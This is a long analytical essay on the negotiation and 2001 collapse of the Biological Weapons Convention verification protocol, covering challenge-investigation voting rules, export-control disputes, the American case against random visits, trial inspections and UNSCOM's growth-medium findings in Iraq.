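The rules were more lenient for a plant that a government had not declared than for one it had described badly, even though a missing plant is usually more worrying. The director-general could ask the government to declare the plant but could not open the clarification procedure on his own initiative, though another state still could. This limit protected governments from a Secretariat that searched press reports for undeclared plants.

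If the neighbour goes further and claims that the plant is working on weapons, it can request a challenge investigation, which the protocol divides into facility investigations and field investigations. The neighbour sends its evidence to the director-general, who checks that the request contains the required information, and then the Council votes. If the Council allows the investigation, the government receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country and must let the team into the plant within 108 hours of being notified. The team may have up to 25 inspectors, in no more than two groups, and may stay for 84 consecutive hours.

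Even these inspectors cannot go wherever they like in the building. They must start with the least intrusive methods. The government can cover sensitive equipment, limit the team's time in a room and refuse to let it take samples, and it has the final say on access. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. A guilty government could therefore keep the proof from the inspectors, but they would see it refuse, and its refusals would appear in a report to the Council.

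A field investigation would have gone to a place where someone might have released an agent or where a suspicious disease had broken out. Up to 30 people could work there for 30 days, or longer if both the Council and the host agreed. Press reports alone were not enough evidence to start an investigation. If it led to a directly relevant building, it could become a facility investigation, but only after another request and another vote.

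### Twenty-six votes

The Council's voting rules determined which side needed a majority, and the rules varied with the kind of accusation. The right-hand column below assumes that all 51 members vote.

| Subject of the investigation | Rule | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged use of biological weapons on the requesting state's own territory | Goes ahead unless three-quarters vote to stop it | 39 to stop it |
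| Alleged use on another state's territory | Goes ahead unless a majority votes to stop it | 26 to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on the requesting state's own territory | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote to stop it | 34 to stop it |
| Suspicious outbreak on another state's territory | Goes ahead only if a majority approves | 26 to start it |
| Suspect facility | Goes ahead only if a majority approves | 26 to start it |

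A state that believed itself under attack could almost always get investigators onto its own territory. Getting them into another state's vaccine plant was harder, because 26 of the 51 members could block the investigation by voting no. Abstentions could also affect the outcome, since only the votes of members "present and voting" counted. If 11 members abstained and the other 40 split evenly, an investigation of alleged use abroad would proceed, but an investigation of a suspect facility would not.

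Had the protocol been in force during the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, a US request for an investigation would have needed up to 26 votes in favour, because the outbreak was on another state's territory. Under the composite text, the Western group would have held 12 seats and Eastern Europe seven. Even if every member of both groups had supported the request, which nobody would have expected during the Cold War, the United States would have needed seven more votes to reach 26.

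An investigation would have taken place whenever the Council decided to hold one. Pearson and colleagues thought this was the essential point, but it would have made access depend on diplomacy as well as evidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter with the accused, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its 41-member council, or 31 members, vote to stop it. Governments that feared for their commercial and military secrets wanted a vote they could win, although nothing about microbes requires a higher bar for entering a vaccine plant than for entering a chemical plant.

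### Export controls and definitions

Two older disputes had held up the rolling text, and the first was about trade. Article III of the Convention forbids parties to help anyone acquire biological weapons. Article X gives them a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes. A government that refuses to sell a fermenter abroad may be carrying out Article III or violating Article X, depending on how the buyer would have used it.

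Many industrial countries coordinate such refusals through the Australia Group, an informal association of exporting states. Many developing countries considered the group discriminatory. Some wanted the protocol to put national export controls under common rules for all members, and others wanted a procedure to review or overturn a refusal. The issue had already come up during the expert study, when delegations pointed out that nobody should use the Convention to restrict transfers for peaceful purposes.

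The developing countries' argument had some merit. A country that declared its plants, admitted visitors and still could not buy equipment would have accepted the treaty's obligations without getting its main benefit. The exporters could answer that they would learn little about a customer's intentions from a small chance of a four-person visit, so they had no reason to stop judging customers for themselves. Weak visits gave the exporters good reason to keep their export controls, and as long as they kept them, the buyers had less reason to accept stronger visits.

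Tóth's compromise left national controls in place. States would have reviewed and reported on them within 180 days, and each year they would have reported total exports of four kinds of dual-use item, including certain fermenters. A state worried about a particular transfer could ask for consultations. In return, the text offered developing countries technical assistance and a Cooperation Committee of 57 states. The committee could examine complaints about trade and make recommendations, but could not overrule an exporter. Pearson and colleagues called this a reasonable balance and expected exporters to approve more sales as they learned more about what their customers did.

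Russia had wanted terms and quantities spelled out, but others thought that doing so would amend Article I. The composite text settled the dispute mostly by reusing the Convention's own words to define a biological weapon and a permitted purpose, so the definitions added nothing that could narrow the ban. It left "biological agents" and "hostile purposes" undefined. A new paragraph limited all definitions and criteria to the working of the protocol. The protocol used its list of agents only to decide what states had to declare, and the list was explicitly not exhaustive.

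Only one part of the protocol kept the quantities that Russia had wanted. Biodefence facilities would have reported how much of the listed agents and toxins they had held over the past year, and the largest amount present at any one time. They could have given ranges, such as "up to 10 grams" or "10–50 grams", instead of exact figures. A facility in the highest range would not have broken any rule.

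### The year 2001

The Ad Hoc Group met on 23 April for its penultimate session. Rissanen (2001), in *Chair's "Composite Text" Receives Mixed Reaction*, reported from Geneva for the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, that first reactions to the composite text were mixed, though Tóth later recalled that most delegations had welcomed it. The delegations then went through the text article by article. The session ended on 11 May with applause and "some sense of accomplishment", according to Rissanen (2001), in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*. The United States did not commit itself during these weeks. President George W. Bush had taken office in January, and his administration was still reviewing the text. Press reports soon suggested that the review would be unfavourable to the protocol.

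When delegations returned on 23 July, they had four weeks left. Tóth still saw work to do on six subjects, including definitions, declarations, investigations and the implementation of Article III. But the mood had improved. Brazil, speaking for 35 countries from several regions, called the composite text a basis for concluding the negotiations. The European Union and Japan agreed. Iran and Cuba, which had been reluctant, said they were ready to work with the text, and India thought the remaining problems could be solved within its framework. Rissanen (2001), in *A Turning Point to Nowhere?*, counted some fifty states supporting the text by the third day, nearly all of those taking part.

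The fifty endorsements overstate how close the group was to agreement, and nobody can now say how many of those countries would have signed. Some diplomats suspected that others had hurried to endorse the text because they expected the United States to block it and wanted credit for supporting it. Accepting a text as a basis for negotiation also commits a country to less than accepting its terms. Australia, which supported the text, told the meeting afterwards that the protocol's success had never depended on the United States alone, since some countries had shown no urgency and others wanted weaker compliance rules or an end to export controls.

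On 25 July, Mahley told the group that the United States would not accept the composite text, "even with changes". The United States objected that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put American biodefence and trade secrets at risk. Delegations had expected trouble with the text, but many were shocked that he also rejected the whole approach of a binding protocol. He promised other ideas in the coming months but did not say what they were.

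Most replies were restrained. Japan expressed disappointment and asked for a few days to reflect. The European Union said it did not share the American view that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Iran complained that Washington would have saved the group a great deal of time and energy by making its position public years earlier. Russia spoke of "disappointment and anxiety".

The other countries could in principle have continued without the United States. Under Tóth's composite text, the protocol would have taken effect after 65 ratifications spread across the world's regions, and no single country could have vetoed its entry into force. The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so the United States could stop it from adopting a text. But in 1996, after India blocked a nuclear test ban treaty at the Geneva disarmament conference, the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly,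 which adopted it by vote.

By the end of the second week, delegations had decided against going ahead without the United States. Diplomats said they did not want to "do a Kyoto", referring to the climate protocol that other governments were then saving without Washington. Many said in private that a biological protocol would be meaningless without the country with the largest biotechnology industry. Some also expected China and Russia to stay out if the Americans did, which would leave only the protocol's supporters to inspect one another. On 3 August, Tóth told the group that an overwhelming majority still supported his text as a basis, but that delegations no longer thought they could finish it.

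In the summer of 2001, the United States refused to join the protocol, and the states that wanted one then chose not to have it without the United States. The second decision gets less attention. Those states based it on who would be in the treaty, not on a conclusion that visits to vaccine plants were worthless.

The group still had to write its report, and it spent its last two weeks trying to agree on one. Delegations argued over whether to say that they had "not yet" fulfilled their mandate, and eventually agreed to say that the mandate remained in force. They had more trouble agreeing on how to describe what had happened on 25 July. Cuba and Iran insisted on naming the United States, which refused to be named even if that meant having no report. Brazil, Chile and Mexico suggested the phrase "one delegation". When that failed too, Tóth proposed keeping only the paragraph on the mandate.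 The Western states accepted, but several members of the Non-Aligned Movement, to which most developing countries belong, found it insufficient. Tóth closed the session without a report in the early hours of 18 August, after six and a half years of negotiation.

The parties met again from 19 November for the Convention's Fifth Review Conference, weeks after someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. On 7 December, the last day, the American delegation proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate and holding annual meetings instead, without having warned its European allies. The proposal had no chance of consensus, and the parties avoided a complete breakdown only by suspending the conference for a year. When it resumed in November 2002, they agreed to hold yearly meetings on subjects such as national laws and the security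 of dangerous germs, but left verification off the agenda. The Ad Hoc Group has not met since 2001, although the parties never formally ended its mandate.

### The Working Group since 2022

The parties did not give verification a formal place in their talks again for twenty years. In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference created a Working Group on strengthening the Convention. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) lists the group's seven topics: compliance and verification, international cooperation, scientific developments, confidence-building, national implementation, help for states under biological attack, and the Convention's institutions and finances.

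The official description of the group's task refers to measures "including possible legally-binding measures". Like the guarded wording of 1994, this leaves open whether the measures will be legally binding. The parties also avoided choosing between starting afresh and resuming the old negotiation. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October 2025, repeats a statement that the new group is "without prejudice" to the mandate of the Ad Hoc Group. States that still want the 2001 protocol and states that rejected it can therefore both say that they have conceded nothing.

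Putting seven topics in one package lets a government that cares mostly about access to technology trade with one that cares mostly about compliance. Tóth's text relied on the same exchange. But the Convention's meetings decide by consensus, so any state that objects to one topic can hold up agreement on all seven.

After the draft, the group held its eighth session from 9 to 13 February 2026 and a ninth later in the year, under the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer. In August 2026 the text was still a draft. Russia and Iran objected to it, and the United States was asking what "legally-binding" meant. Further sessions are due on 7–11 and 14–16 December 2026. The parties have not agreed on any inspection measure, and the scheme of 120 visits a year in Tóth's text remains the most detailed that governments have negotiated for checking a ban on biological weapons.

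## Was the protocol worth having? The American case and the replies

In 2001 governments still disagreed about whether the protocol would make anyone safer. The Americans objected that it would not catch cheats, and supporters answered that catching them had never been its main purpose. On a third view, politics in Washington and elsewhere mattered more than the argument about inspections.

### The American case

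In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, Mahley first argued that declarations would cover an almost arbitrary subset of the thousands, or tens of thousands, of American sites he estimated might be relevant. Visitors would then see only a random sample of that subset, which he called "twice-removed randomness". He also said most visits would go to countries with large biotechnology industries, which he considered the least likely to cheat.

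Invented numbers show how quickly the chances shrink. Suppose a country has 10,000 facilities that could do weapons work. Its government declares 100 of them, and inspectors make seven random visits a year, the most that the composite text allowed in one country. If a secret programme is equally likely to be in any of the 10,000, there is a 1 per cent chance that its site is on the declared list. A declared site has a 7 per cent chance of a visit in a given year. The chance that visitors reach the programme that year is therefore

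0.01 × 0.07 = 0.0007,

or about one in 1,400. The visitors would still have to recognise what they saw. If they managed that one time in five, the chance would fall to about one in 7,000.

The location of the declared sites makes the odds worse. If nine-tenths of them are in countries that nobody suspects, a purely random draw would send about 68 of every 75 visits to those countries. The limits on visits per country would have moved some of these visits to other countries.

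Mahley did not think stricter inspections would help. His government had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible, which it thought most other countries would refuse. It had concluded that even these would put more secrets at risk without providing useful, accurate or complete information.

These doubts predated the Bush administration, whatever other reasons it had for its decision in 2001. Roberts (2003), in *Arms Control without Arms Control*, a defence of that decision, cites a 1951 report to President Truman that described detecting biological warfare work by inspection as "practically impossible". Ronald Lehman, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave three reasons for the same view in 1991: biological plants have no distinctive signatures; a negotiated system would not be intrusive enough to find hidden facilities, and would create false confidence;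 and a highly intrusive one would open companies and government laboratories to espionage.

In *The BWC Protocol*, Kenneth Ward (2004), deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, traced the failure to the 1994 negotiating mandate, which covered four subjects. Western states wanted measures to promote compliance, which went together with confidence-building measures. Russia demanded definitions and "objective criteria" in return for its support, and the developing countries insisted on peaceful trade and cooperation. Because the Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, each side could block the others' subjects until it got its own.

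Ward describes how Russia and the developing countries used this power. Russia at first wanted challenge investigations to require authorisation from the Security Council, where it had a veto, and later proposed to exclude evidence from defectors. In 1999 the Non-Aligned Movement proposed reducing the number of random visits in any year when requests for technical assistance exceeded the planned number. Ward concludes that the talks could end only in a protocol that damaged the Convention or in no protocol. Like Zelicoff, he infers Russia's motives from its proposals, but the proposals are on record.

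### What "verifiable" meant

American negotiators also had a standard that the protocol could not meet. According to Zelicoff, they required a verification system to have at least a 50 per cent chance of identifying a violation before anyone deployed or used the weapons. He writes that no other delegation ever discussed this standard in detail.

Random visits fail this test even at a declared plant, where the inspectors' odds are best. If the plant has a 7 per cent chance of a visit each year and visitors always recognise a weapons programme, the chance that the programme goes undetected for ten years is 0.93^10, or about 48 per cent. It therefore takes ten years for detection to become more likely than not. If visitors recognise the programme one time in five, it takes about 50 years. A government could build and use its weapons long before then.

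Supporters of the protocol could accept this arithmetic. In *Allergic Reaction*, written shortly before the American rejection, Rosenberg agreed that the Convention was not verifiable in the American sense, which she described as detecting a violation with high confidence before it becomes a militarily significant threat to the United States. Ambassador Mahley had told Congress in September 2000 that his government had never judged that the protocol would make the Convention "effectively verifiable". He said the government wanted more openness about dual-use facilities, which could make cheating more complicated.

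The descriptions of the American standard do not quite match. High confidence is stricter than even odds. Roberts gives another version, a better than even chance of reaching a definitive conclusion about whether a suspect activity violates the Convention. Zelicoff's version covers violations at sites nobody has heard of, whereas Roberts's applies to activities that someone already suspects. A good system of challenge investigations might therefore meet Roberts's standard and still fail Zelicoff's. The European governments that called the Convention verifiable did not settle on a number either, so the two sides often meant different things by "verifiable".

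### Grounds for suspicion

Rosenberg, who chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists, wrote that the protocol was "not designed to find the smoking gun". Its purpose was to raise or remove suspicions, so that intelligence services could concentrate on the right places. Visitors would check whether a plant's capabilities fitted its stated purpose, without needing to learn everything it did. For example, a factory that supplied veterinary vaccine to a small country but had equipment to make ten times as much would have to explain why.

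She took the main argument about deterrence from Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA. A government that wants biological weapons would ideally hide the work in a commercial plant, which has an innocent reason to buy dual-use equipment and materials. But if the government must declare the plant, visitors may learn enough there to become seriously suspicious. MacEachin expected the government to avoid this risk by moving the work to a secret, undeclared site. The work would then lose its commercial cover, and any sign of suspicious activity could lead to close surveillance or a challenge investigation.

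MacEachin's argument exposes a weakness in the sampling calculation. The figure of one in 1,400 is based on the cheating government placing its programme at random. But the government would choose the site, and might well prefer one of the 100 plants it must declare. Each of those has about a 52 per cent chance of at least one visit in ten years. If that risk drives the programme elsewhere, random visits will never find it, but they will have made cheating harder. A low detection rate is therefore consistent with MacEachin's argument, but also with visits that deter nobody, which makes his argument difficult to test.

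The threat of visits also works only if the declared plants include most of those that could provide useful commercial cover. The composite text left out many plants, and a cheat who could move to a factory that didn't have to be declared would lose very little. Ward raises the possibility that a state could keep no stockpile and take over a civilian plant only once it had decided to attack. Such a state would need no commercial cover until then. The threat of visits would probably be most effective against a large standing programme and least effective against a small one held in reserve.

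The most detailed reply to Mahley came from three British academics, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001). In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, they argued that the declared facilities would not be an arbitrary subset, because the rules selected those most relevant to the Convention. National surveys had suggested that Canada would declare 30 to 50 facilities, Italy 40 and the five Nordic countries together 50. These figures are compatible with Mahley's, which covered all the sites that might matter rather than only those that governments would have had to declare. The real question was whether a cheat would want to use a declared site.

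They also compared the protocol with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States had accepted. If states declared 2,500 biological facilities worldwide, random visits would reach up to 3.6 per cent of them each year. For 2000, the chemical inspectorate planned to inspect 8 per cent of the sites in the least restricted of its three classes of listed chemicals, and only 0.1 per cent of about 5,500 other organic chemical plants. So the United States had already accepted very sparse inspection of some plants. But the same plan covered 70 per cent of the sites in the most restricted class and 38 per cent in the next. The comparison therefore also supports Mahley's argument, because chemical inspectors could concentrate on a few dangerous substances and biological inspectors could not.

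Pearson and colleagues objected most to Mahley's test, which was whether the protocol would reliably uncover illicit work. They asked instead whether it would be better than the Convention alone, under which governments exchanged patchy yearly forms and nobody visited any sites. By that comparison, even a modest gain would count in the protocol's favour, unless the visits did harm.

Some governments outside Europe also thought visits were worth having. In July 1998 Australia joined 28 other states, including the United States, in a working paper that called for visits to encourage accurate declarations and increase "transparency and confidence". Australia had already held a practice visit at one of its production facilities, and it later held another at a biodefence facility. By the time Brazil spoke for 35 countries in July 2001, it had tried the kind of inspection it was supporting, in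 a practice visit with Britain at a vaccine and serum plant.

A chance of detection well below 50 per cent can deter cheating. If a government expects exposure to do it ten times as much harm as the weapons would do it good, a one-in-ten chance of exposure is enough. But suspicion alone does a government little harm unless others act on it, and the record here was discouraging. In November 2001 Under Secretary of State John Bolton publicly accused six states, including Iraq and North Korea, of violating the Convention. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, point out that the United States could have called a formal consultation under Article V, as Cuba had done in 1997. A journalist asked Bolton whether it would, and got no answer. If governments do not pursue the suspicions they already have, giving them more grounds for suspicion will not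 deter much cheating.

### Secrets and the price of access

Mahley argued that visits would do harm. A drug company's total capacity shows how large a market it expects, and the arrangement of its equipment may show how it gets better output. The company would have to cover or withhold a great deal to protect such details, which might make it look guilty. A competitor or hostile government could then make an accusation that the company could refute only by revealing more.

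Roberts wrote that bringing a drug to market cost more than $500 million and took about 15 years. Companies had not patented many of the organisms and processes involved. He thought a visitor who secretly wiped a laboratory bench could carry away years of research.

But the composite text already limited what visitors could see, and declarations did not have to contain trade secrets. Pearson and colleagues compared the maximum of seven visits with the roughly 22,000 inspections that the US Food and Drug Administration alone made each year. The comparison is imperfect, because an American regulator answers to American law in a way that an international visitor does not, but Rosenberg observes that foreign regulators inspected American drug plants too. Mahley himself had testified in September 2000 that the United States had not lost its secrets through chemical inspections, and that he was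 confident of achieving equal protection for biology before any protocol took effect.

Roberts's own figures also weaken the claim that only American companies had so much to lose. The United States made about 45 per cent of the world's drugs and Europe about 42 per cent, yet the European governments accepted the text. Roberts believes they played down the danger, but their industries faced almost the same commercial risk, so that risk alone cannot explain why the United States refused.

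The objection about biodefence was stronger, because the American programme was by far the largest in the world. Roberts feared that detailed declarations would show an attacker where American defences were weak. If the government withheld the details, others might accuse it of running a secret weapons programme, and it could not answer them without disclosing those details. Pearson and his co-authors, often called the Bradford group, replied that no declaration had to reveal a vulnerability. They also said that other states with biodefence programmes were content with the declarations, but those states had less to expose.

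The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have explained that an arms agreement needs enough monitoring to assure each side that the other is complying, but that monitoring can also reveal what an enemy would need for an attack. For example, a visitor who learns which diseases a country's vaccines cover also learns which diseases they don't cover. If one side needs more access than the other can safely allow, they will not reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one to an arms race. A countable material eases this problem because inspectors can limit themselves to measuring it.

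Coe and Vaynman argue that more access gives more reassurance but also has drawbacks. Mahley went further, claiming that in biology even the greatest possible access would not reassure anyone. If he was right, the limits on access in the composite text barely weakened the protocol, because the inspectors would have failed even without them.

### Who made the protocol weak

Rosenberg did not accept this, and she blamed Washington for much of the weakness it complained about. The United States had insisted on exempting many biodefence facilities from declaration, and in 2001 it also decided to oppose the declaration of any production plants except those making vaccines. She attributed the ban on sampling during visits and the rule that hosts control access to American demands. American negotiators also weakened the stated purpose of random visits from "confirming the accuracy of declarations"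 to "increasing confidence in the consistency of declarations". She thought the real motive for rejection was an ideological belief that treaties constrain the United States without providing perfect security.

The exemptions do not prove bad faith, because a government that fears exposure can ask for limits and then honestly conclude that what is left isn't worth the trouble. But the exemptions do make the composite text a poor guide to the best that biological inspection could achieve, since the text is what remained after the United States, Russia, China, Iran and others had each removed or resisted what they disliked.

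Divisions within Washington made matters worse. Rosenberg, Ward and Zelicoff disagree about the protocol's value, but all three say the Clinton administration lacked firm leadership on it. According to Ward, one group of officials wanted a system modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, while another wanted limited declarations and strong challenge investigations. American policy began close to the second group's position and slowly moved towards a mixture of the two, which still did not satisfy the European Union. The Western states therefore could not unite against Russian and Non-Aligned demands.

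Other governments used the United States as cover for their own positions. Rosenberg wrote that in the spring of 2001 Washington's silence allowed China, Libya, Cuba, Iran and Pakistan to use it "as a shield for their views". Ward, who took the opposite side, later called the United States a convenient scapegoat for states that wanted to conceal their own part in the deadlock. On 4 May 2001 a group including China, Iran and Pakistan called for a return to the old rolling text. Pakistan wanted states to be able to refuse a challenge investigation on grounds of national security. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks.

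Ward concludes that the talks would inevitably have failed even without the American rejection, while Rosenberg believes that agreement was close. The evidence cannot establish either view, because Washington refused first and no other government had to reveal what it would finally have accepted.

### Disputed facts and different standards

Some of these disagreements were about facts. Trial visits could help show whether inspectors leave a lawful plant better informed or with new, baseless suspicions. Experience with chemical inspections could show whether visitors leak secrets. It was harder to predict whether cheating states would join. The Bradford group thought that most would stay out, because membership would raise their risk of exposure. Roberts observed that several states accused of having biological weapons seemed quite prepared to sign, apparently without fear. If most cheating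 states stayed out, the protocol's visitors would seldom have entered the most worrying countries, although a refusal to join would have attracted attention. Any that joined would have had to submit declarations and accept visits, but they may have judged those obligations harmless.

Evidence of this kind could not settle how much verification was enough. American doubts about detecting violations changed little between 1991 and 2001, and the Clinton and George W. Bush administrations differed mainly over whether an imperfect protocol was worth having. In 1991 the United States blocked negotiations because it thought no international system could verify the ban. According to Ward, the Clinton administration shared this doubt but believed that a protocol that fell short of verification could still deter violations. The Bush administration decided that such a protocol was not worth its risks.

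Bolton defended the rejection by quoting a 1993 congressional report, which described the issue as a political debate about whether uncertainty would "hamper more severely the verifier or the violator". American officials worried about their own uncertainty, since visits might produce false alarms or false comfort. Supporters of the protocol focused on the violator, who could never be sure what a visitor would notice. Britain defended the text as a useful addition to other measures, which Roberts called "thin gruel". Dando and Whitby (2025), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*, find it hard not to conclude that two decades have been wasted. By Zelicoff's standard, the parties lost much less, because the visits they gave up would not have verified the ban.

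## What inspectors found in trial visits, in Iraq and in Russia

Governments on both sides of the 2001 dispute could cite experience with inspections. Several had held trial visits at lawful plants and laboratories. UN inspectors had spent years investigating Iraq's weapons programme, and American and British experts had visited parts of the far larger Soviet programme.

### The American mock inspections

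Between 1994 and 1996 the US government staged mock inspections at vaccine plants, university and medical school laboratories and its own biodefence sites. According to Zelicoff, no other party to the Convention ran scientifically controlled trials. The inspectors did not know the site or anyone who worked there. To resemble a real team, each group needed industrial microbiologists, laboratory scientists, weapons and biodefence specialists, and interpreters. The organisers tested several scenarios, including visits meant only to build confidence or check a declaration, and investigations of alleged production or use.

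Only the investigations of alleged use could reliably confirm or rule out a violation. The visits that involved no accusation "failed miserably", in Zelicoff's words. The teams had less confidence in legal facilities after visiting them than when they arrived.

Zelicoff gives three reasons. Lawful vaccine and drug plants do almost everything a weapons plant does. Even small laboratories seldom keep their records of organisms and toxins in one place, so their declarations contain mistakes, which an inspector may take for deliberate omissions. Laboratories also differ widely in how they handle, store and dispose of microbes, so the teams had no standard practice to compare a site with.

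Suppose, for illustration, that one plant in 100 hides weapons work, and that visits leave a question unanswered at 90 per cent of the guilty plants and 60 per cent of the lawful ones. The chance that a plant is guilty then rises from 1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent if a visit leaves a question open, and falls to about 0.25 per cent if it doesn't. Visitors who knew these rates would learn little from a visit, and muddled records wouldn't alarm them much. Over many visits to lawful plants, their average confidence that the plants were lawful would rise very slightly. So if the American teams generally lost confidence in lawful sites, they had probably expected lawful laboratories to be tidier than they are.

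Experience could correct that error, because members of a permanent inspectorate would soon learn that scattered records and odd local habits are normal. Pearson hoped years of declarations would teach the same lesson. Experience would help much less with the resemblance between vaccine work and weapons work. As long as lawful and illegal plants raise questions at similar rates, even a very experienced inspector can't easily tell them apart.

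Zelicoff concedes that the exercises were far from exhaustive, but says they suggested that a visit with a vague purpose is more likely to end in ambiguity than an investigation of a particular allegation. American officials came to think that visits could weaken the Convention unless the protocol severely limited them and presented them as "familiarization", not as a way to clarify anything.

### Twelve trials with the opposite result

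Rosenberg counts 12 trial visits that other countries, most of them American allies, had reported to the negotiators by the summer of 2001. Half involved more than one country or included foreign observers. All 12 reports concluded that visits without an accusation would strengthen the Convention and increase confidence in compliance, and that the hosts could protect confidential information.

The American organisers judged their trials by whether a team could confirm or rule out a violation. The other governments asked whether a visit would be useful, and clearing up one confusing entry in a declaration could be enough. A visit could therefore meet their standard and still be inconclusive by the American one.

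The governments that ran the trials also had positions to defend. A state that had proposed visits was unlikely to submit a report in Geneva calling them worthless, so 12 favourable results out of 12 are weaker evidence than they seem. The American blinding kept inspectors from relying on what they already knew about a site, but they must still have known that they were taking part in an American exercise. It also did not control for the expectations of the officials who designed the test and interpreted the results.

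Outsiders could not settle the matter by comparing the reports. Rosenberg writes that the United States submitted no official reports on trials to the negotiations. Zelicoff says that Washington did share the results with its Western allies, but that one member of the National Security Council staff held back the study until late in the talks, although most agencies thought that releasing it would make the debate more productive. The unfavourable evidence therefore reached the public mainly through a delegate who opposed the visits, and it reached most other governments too late to influence the text.

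Neither set of trials seems to have measured how often inspectors would detect a violation. To measure this, the organisers would have needed some sites that were violating the ban, or at least lawful sites where they had planted signs of illicit work, such as false purchase records. They could then have counted how often a team noticed the signs, and how often it raised the same alarm at a lawful site where nothing had been planted. Without both numbers, a trial can show that visits are tolerable or confusing, but not how much protection they give.

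A 1999 American law required the government to thoroughly assess, by experiment and analysis, what on-site inspections could and could not do for the Convention. Five years later it had not done so, according to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban* (2004), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. To design the missing trials, CSIS had brought together more than a dozen scientists and managers from the American drug and biotechnology industries, including two former weapons inspectors. They were openly sceptical of the claim that nobody could verify the Convention and considered it premature.

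Their trial inspection would last five days on site. Before travelling, the inspectors would study public information about the plant and adapt their tactics and the team's make-up. On arrival they would tour the site, examine its collection of microbial strains and take a sample of the final product. They would then go through deliberately overlapping records, interview managers and production-line staff, and cross-check important facts. The aim was to judge whether the plant's activities made sense operationally, scientifically and financially. A company could black out confidential data unrelated to compliance. The first trials would test the basic idea, and later ones would be more demanding.

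This was much more intrusive than the transparency visits in the composite text, which allowed only four visitors and no sampling. The industry experts thought sampling was the strongest tool for finding direct proof, apart from studying documents. Their willingness to allow it weakens the argument that commercial secrecy made serious inspection impossible. But they spoke as individuals, several of them retired, and their proposal did not require any company to admit inspectors. The published plans also contained no results because the trials had not yet taken place.

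### Growth medium in Iraq

In Iraq the inspectors faced a government that really was hiding a weapons programme. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council made the destruction of Iraq's biological, chemical and longer-range missile programmes a condition of the ceasefire, and in April 1991 it created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry this out. UNSCOM could inspect any site without notice and demand any document. Sanctions on Iraqi oil exports were to stay in place until Iraq complied. No arms control treaty gives its inspectors such powers, and a government would be unlikely to accept them unless it had just lost a war.

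Even so, the biological inspectors made slow progress. In August 1991 Iraq admitted to a small programme of military research but denied having made any weapons. Inspectors also visited Al Hakam, Iraq's main production site. Iraq described it as a civilian factory for animal feed, and the inspectors could not disprove this from what they saw there.

The case against Iraq eventually came from trade records. UNSCOM asked supplier countries and companies what they had sold to Iraq, and learned that it had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988. Iraq said it had bought the medium for hospital use. But Iraqi hospitals needed less than 200 kg a year. At 200 kg a year, the purchase would have lasted about 195 years, and the medium would have spoiled within a few years. Much of the shipment had also come in large drums, although hospital laboratories normally buy small packages.

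Inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the bacterial growth medium Iraq had bought, which left 17 tonnes unexplained. Normal use by every hospital from 1988 to 1994 would have accounted for only 1.4 tonnes. Iraq claimed that an official had ordered far too much by mistake, and that rioters in 1991 had destroyed stocks sent to provincial hospitals. UNSCOM did not believe this. In April 1995 it reported to the Security Council that Iraq had failed to account for the material, and that there was a high risk that Iraq had used it to make agents for weapons.

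On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk, but still denied putting them into weapons. In August, Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then acknowledged that it had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads, and handed over a large collection of documents. UNSCOM described these disclosures to the UN Security Council that October.

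The defector was only partly responsible for exposing the programme, though many accounts give him the credit. Iraq admitted production five weeks before he left, after inspectors pressed it about missing growth medium, and admitted the weapons only after he had gone. By accounting for the medium, inspectors could show that Iraq had used far more than its hospitals needed, but they could not show what had happened to the product.

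Zelicoff takes Iraq as a warning. Inspectors there had more access than any others in the history of arms control, yet he writes that every UNSCOM executive director regretted its failure to reveal the full extent of the biological programme and questioned whether traditional verification suited biology. If four years with such powers were not enough, a few days under the composite text would hardly do better. Rosenberg draws the opposite lesson because, in her view, the inspectors were good at noticing what did not fit a site's stated purpose and quickly worked out which questions to ask. Proof was harder to get, but they needed to know those questions before they could look for it.

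Both readings fit the facts. By Zelicoff's standard of detecting a violation before anyone deploys the weapons, the inspections were bound to fail, because Iraq had filled its bombs and warheads before UNSCOM existed. They met Rosenberg's more modest standard by turning a vague suspicion into a specific discrepancy that Iraq could not explain. But the protocol Rosenberg was defending would have given visitors very few of UNSCOM's powers. Transparency visitors under the composite text could not have demanded a health ministry's purchasing files or gone from hospital to hospital weighing drums. The Iraqi case therefore supports searching for inconsistencies more than it supports the visits proposed in 2001.

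The method also depended on Iraq's circumstances. Iraq bought its medium abroad, from suppliers that kept records, and bought far more than any estimate of civilian demand could explain. A country that makes its own medium, or has a large vaccine industry, could hide the same 17 tonnes in its ordinary consumption, because even a careful inspector might not be able to estimate lawful use to within 17 tonnes.

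Growth medium has another weakness as a countable material, which became clear only later. Missing plutonium still exists somewhere, but missing medium may have been used to grow a culture, spoiled or poured down a drain. The gap in Iraq's accounts was therefore good evidence of what Iraq had done before 1991, but little evidence of what it still had. Enemark (2000), in *Protection Pending*, a study of how to strengthen the Convention, notes that the UN still suspected Iraq of keeping a biological programme despite UNSCOM's inspections since the Gulf War.

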